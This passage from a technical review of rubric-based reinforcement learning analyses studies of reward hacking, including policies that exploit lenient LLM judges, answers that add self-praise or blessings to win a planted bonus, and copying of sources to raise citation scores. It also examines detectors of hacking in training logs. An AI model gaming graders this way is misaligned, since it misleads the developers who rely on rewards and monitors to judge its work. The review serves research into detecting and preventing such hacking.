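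The researchers measured these gains themselves. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly. The multiple-choice gain mostly avoids this problem, but it is much smaller.

The score was 37.2% with or without criteria that penalise common errors. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model struggles to predict which errors another model will make. The wording of the criteria may also contribute. In the bicarbonate rubric, the penalty criterion describes the error, which is failing to mention the risk of correcting the acidosis too quickly. The weighted-sum method adds credit whenever an answer satisfies such a criterion, so an answer that omits the risk would gain credit if the judge read the criterion literally.

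### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric cannot cover facts its author didn't know or tricks the policy hasn't learned yet. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using rubrics that change during training. GPT-4.1 first writes criteria from the results of a web search. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's latest reports and search results and writes more criteria. Some reward strengths the rubric doesn't cover yet, and others penalise faults such as copying sources word for word. GPT-4.1-mini then scores each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.

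To keep the rubric short, a program removes added criteria on which all the reports get the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most. This suits GRPO, which compares reports within a group, but it also removes any criterion that every report fails, even one that describes their most serious fault. A later report that fixes the fault then gets no reward for doing so unless GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again.

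The table shows the model's scores on four benchmarks before and after this training, with OpenAI's commercial system for comparison.

| Benchmark | DR Tulu before | DR Tulu after | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 88.3 | 79.6 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 | 53.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 | 79.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 45.4 | 46.9 |

Shao and colleagues ran DR Tulu's tests themselves, following the benchmarks' official procedures. DR Tulu gained 11 points on average and finished 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's system, a lead that came entirely from ScholarQA-CS2. Citation precision and recall make up half of that benchmark's score, which favors DR Tulu because it cites specific passages, while commercial systems typically link only to whole pages. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study also often disagreed with ScholarQA-CS2 scores, so DR Tulu's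 16-point rise on that benchmark is weak evidence that experts would prefer the new reports.

The changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain, adding at most 2 points to what the initial search-based criteria achieved alone. In a shorter test with fixed rewards, training with a single general prompt barely changed the average, from 54.7 to 54.8. Search-based rubrics raised it to 56.7, but again the whole increase came from ScholarQA-CS2.

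### When the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet

A rubric reward can fail because the judge applies the rubric badly or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions and limited answers to 2,000 tokens, so they were much shorter than research reports.

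Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results with the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of their weight all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the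 weak judge at similar rates.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy is not exploiting the judge more. Suppose that in each period the judge starts wrongly crediting five criteria just because its verdicts vary. The rate is 50% if the policy also learns to satisfy five new criteria, but rises to 71% if learning slows and the policy satisfies only two new ones.

HealthBench provides better evidence of harm because it uses separate rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Each result comes from a single training run.

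The researchers also had language models classify 53,447 criteria that a judge had wrongly marked as met. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the rubric required three. In 35%, the judge inferred something that the answer never stated, or accepted a claim without the required explanation. In the other 29%, it gave credit for a related idea or for merely being on topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might prevent many of the errors in the first group.

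Checking every criterion with three expensive models is not always practical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper warning sign. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the weak judge's score kept rising until about the end of training.

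In the same check, the untrained model's panel score on medical questions was 0.75 when it could see the rubric and 0.25 when it could not. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. The model could already do most of what the rubrics required, so much of what it had to learn was which points a rubric would probably include.

### When the rubric leaves out what matters

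A stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics lacked. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
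|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 28% of the first kind to 43%, and from 52% of the second kind to 50%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns do not prove that the rubrics' balance caused the decline.

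The judges without the rubric still had instructions that worked against long answers. They had to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The factual scale also counts errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer nearly three times as long can lose points even if the same proportion of its claims is wrong. In the study, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more wrong claims, but the proportion of wrong claims was no higher. No people compared the answers, and a reader who wanted thorough coverage might have preferred the longer ones. Still, the fall of 2.9 points in conciseness is large, and each of the three models chose the original answers on at least 68% of questions.

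In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science.

Two newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training. *RubricArmor* describes *Rubric Dropout* (2026) as omitting a random subset of the criteria at every step, so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Random omission may make a judge's errors harder to exploit, but it cannot add criteria missing from the original rubric.

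### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers don't know all of a judge's biases or exactly when the policy starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore added a known bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge scored each answer with a rubric, and another added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed three-part structure. The bonus was large, since they counted any rubric score above 0.5 as success.

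They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction-following and health tasks, making eight combinations. The policy exploited the bias in six of them. In the other two, it did not learn to add blessings to the instruction-following answers or the three-part structure to the health answers.

The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. They also built a detector, an LLM agent that reads the training logs without seeing the separate rubric score or being told what the bias is.

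| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Hacking began, step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | Health | 68 | 75 |
| Particular words | Health | 91 | 86 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 132 |
| Three-part structure | Instructions | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 454 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 482 |

The policy took longest to exploit self-praise. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones. For the other four runs in the table, the odds were roughly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature often accompanies good work, because training then reinforces both. Six runs are too few to establish this, but if it is true, length and headings would be especially easy to exploit in research reports, where both often accompany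 good content.

The self-praise bias took longest to appear and did the most harm. On HealthBench, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without an added bias raised it to 47.4. Training with the bonuses for particular words and for blessings raised it slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

The detector's estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs. In the sixth, the three-part structure spread so gradually that its estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. A simpler monitor, which examined sampled answers one step at a time, missed the hacking in three runs. However, the detector worked on complete logs after training and could compare early answers with late ones, so the test does not show that it could have detected hacking in time to stop a run.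 The test also does not measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking.

### Citations as a checkable reward

Citation precision and recall are narrower measures than most rubric criteria. Precision is the share of citations that support their claims, and recall is the share of claims that are supported by a citation. If a report makes 50 claims and gives one citation for each of 40 of them, and 32 of those citations support their claims, precision is 80% (32/40) and recall is 64% (32/50). Both can serve as rewards because a judge only has to compare a claim with the passage it cites. But the judge is usually still an LLM and can make the same mistakes GPT-4o-mini did, such as accepting a passage because it is on the right topic.

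The policy can raise both scores to 100% by deleting the 18 unsupported claims. This improves the report if those claims are false. But if they are conclusions the report draws from several sources, there may be no single passage that supports them, and deleting them removes the analysis the reader wanted.

Copying the sources also raises precision. Shao and colleagues cite this as a trick that their negative criteria can catch. Human raters also reward copying when they judge only faithfulness. In Krishna and colleagues' study, one model's summaries of biomedical articles scored higher than the articles' own abstracts because the model copied so much. About 87% of the word pairs in its summaries appeared in the source, compared with 54% for the abstracts.

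Neither measure shows whether a source is reliable, whether the report left out contrary evidence or whether its claims answer the question. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-curated questions about disease-causing gene variants. It was competitive with search systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini in how well its citations supported its claims, but those systems included more of the facts the experts required.

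A citation reward may also add little to a good rubric. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the citation reward, the two versions performed about equally well.

### Narrow scores and broad scores

A simple model shows when a narrow but accurate score is better than a broad but unreliable one. Suppose a report's quality is the sum of four independent parts, including citation support, and that each part follows a bell curve and varies equally. A perfect citation check then picks the better of two reports 67% of the time. A general judge that is also right 67% of the time, and whose only errors are random, is equally useful. With either one, best-of-16 sampling raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations of one part.

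If the general judge is right 56.4% of the time, the average on LongJudgeBench, the gain is only 0.71, and the citation check is the better choice even though it ignores three quarters of what makes a report good. The true difference between the two is probably smaller, because ties lower the LongJudgeBench average.

The comparison changes if raising the narrow score harms other parts of the report. Suppose reports get better citation scores by copying, and each unit gained in citation support lowers each of the other three parts by 0.4. Each unit then changes quality by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and choosing the best-cited of 16 reports lowers quality by 0.35. A more capable judge would not help, because the citation check is already perfectly accurate.

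The pressure from a narrow reward does not cancel out over many training updates as a general judge's random errors do. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy is probably an example, because its answers became longer and less relevant even though a strong judge applied the rubrics fairly accurately. A developer could limit this pressure by capping the narrow reward, for example by giving no extra credit once citations support 95% of a report's claims. The policy would then gain nothing from copying more, and a broader judgement would decide between reports that reach the cap. None of these experiments tested such a cap, and its value would depend on how hard the broader judge is to hack.
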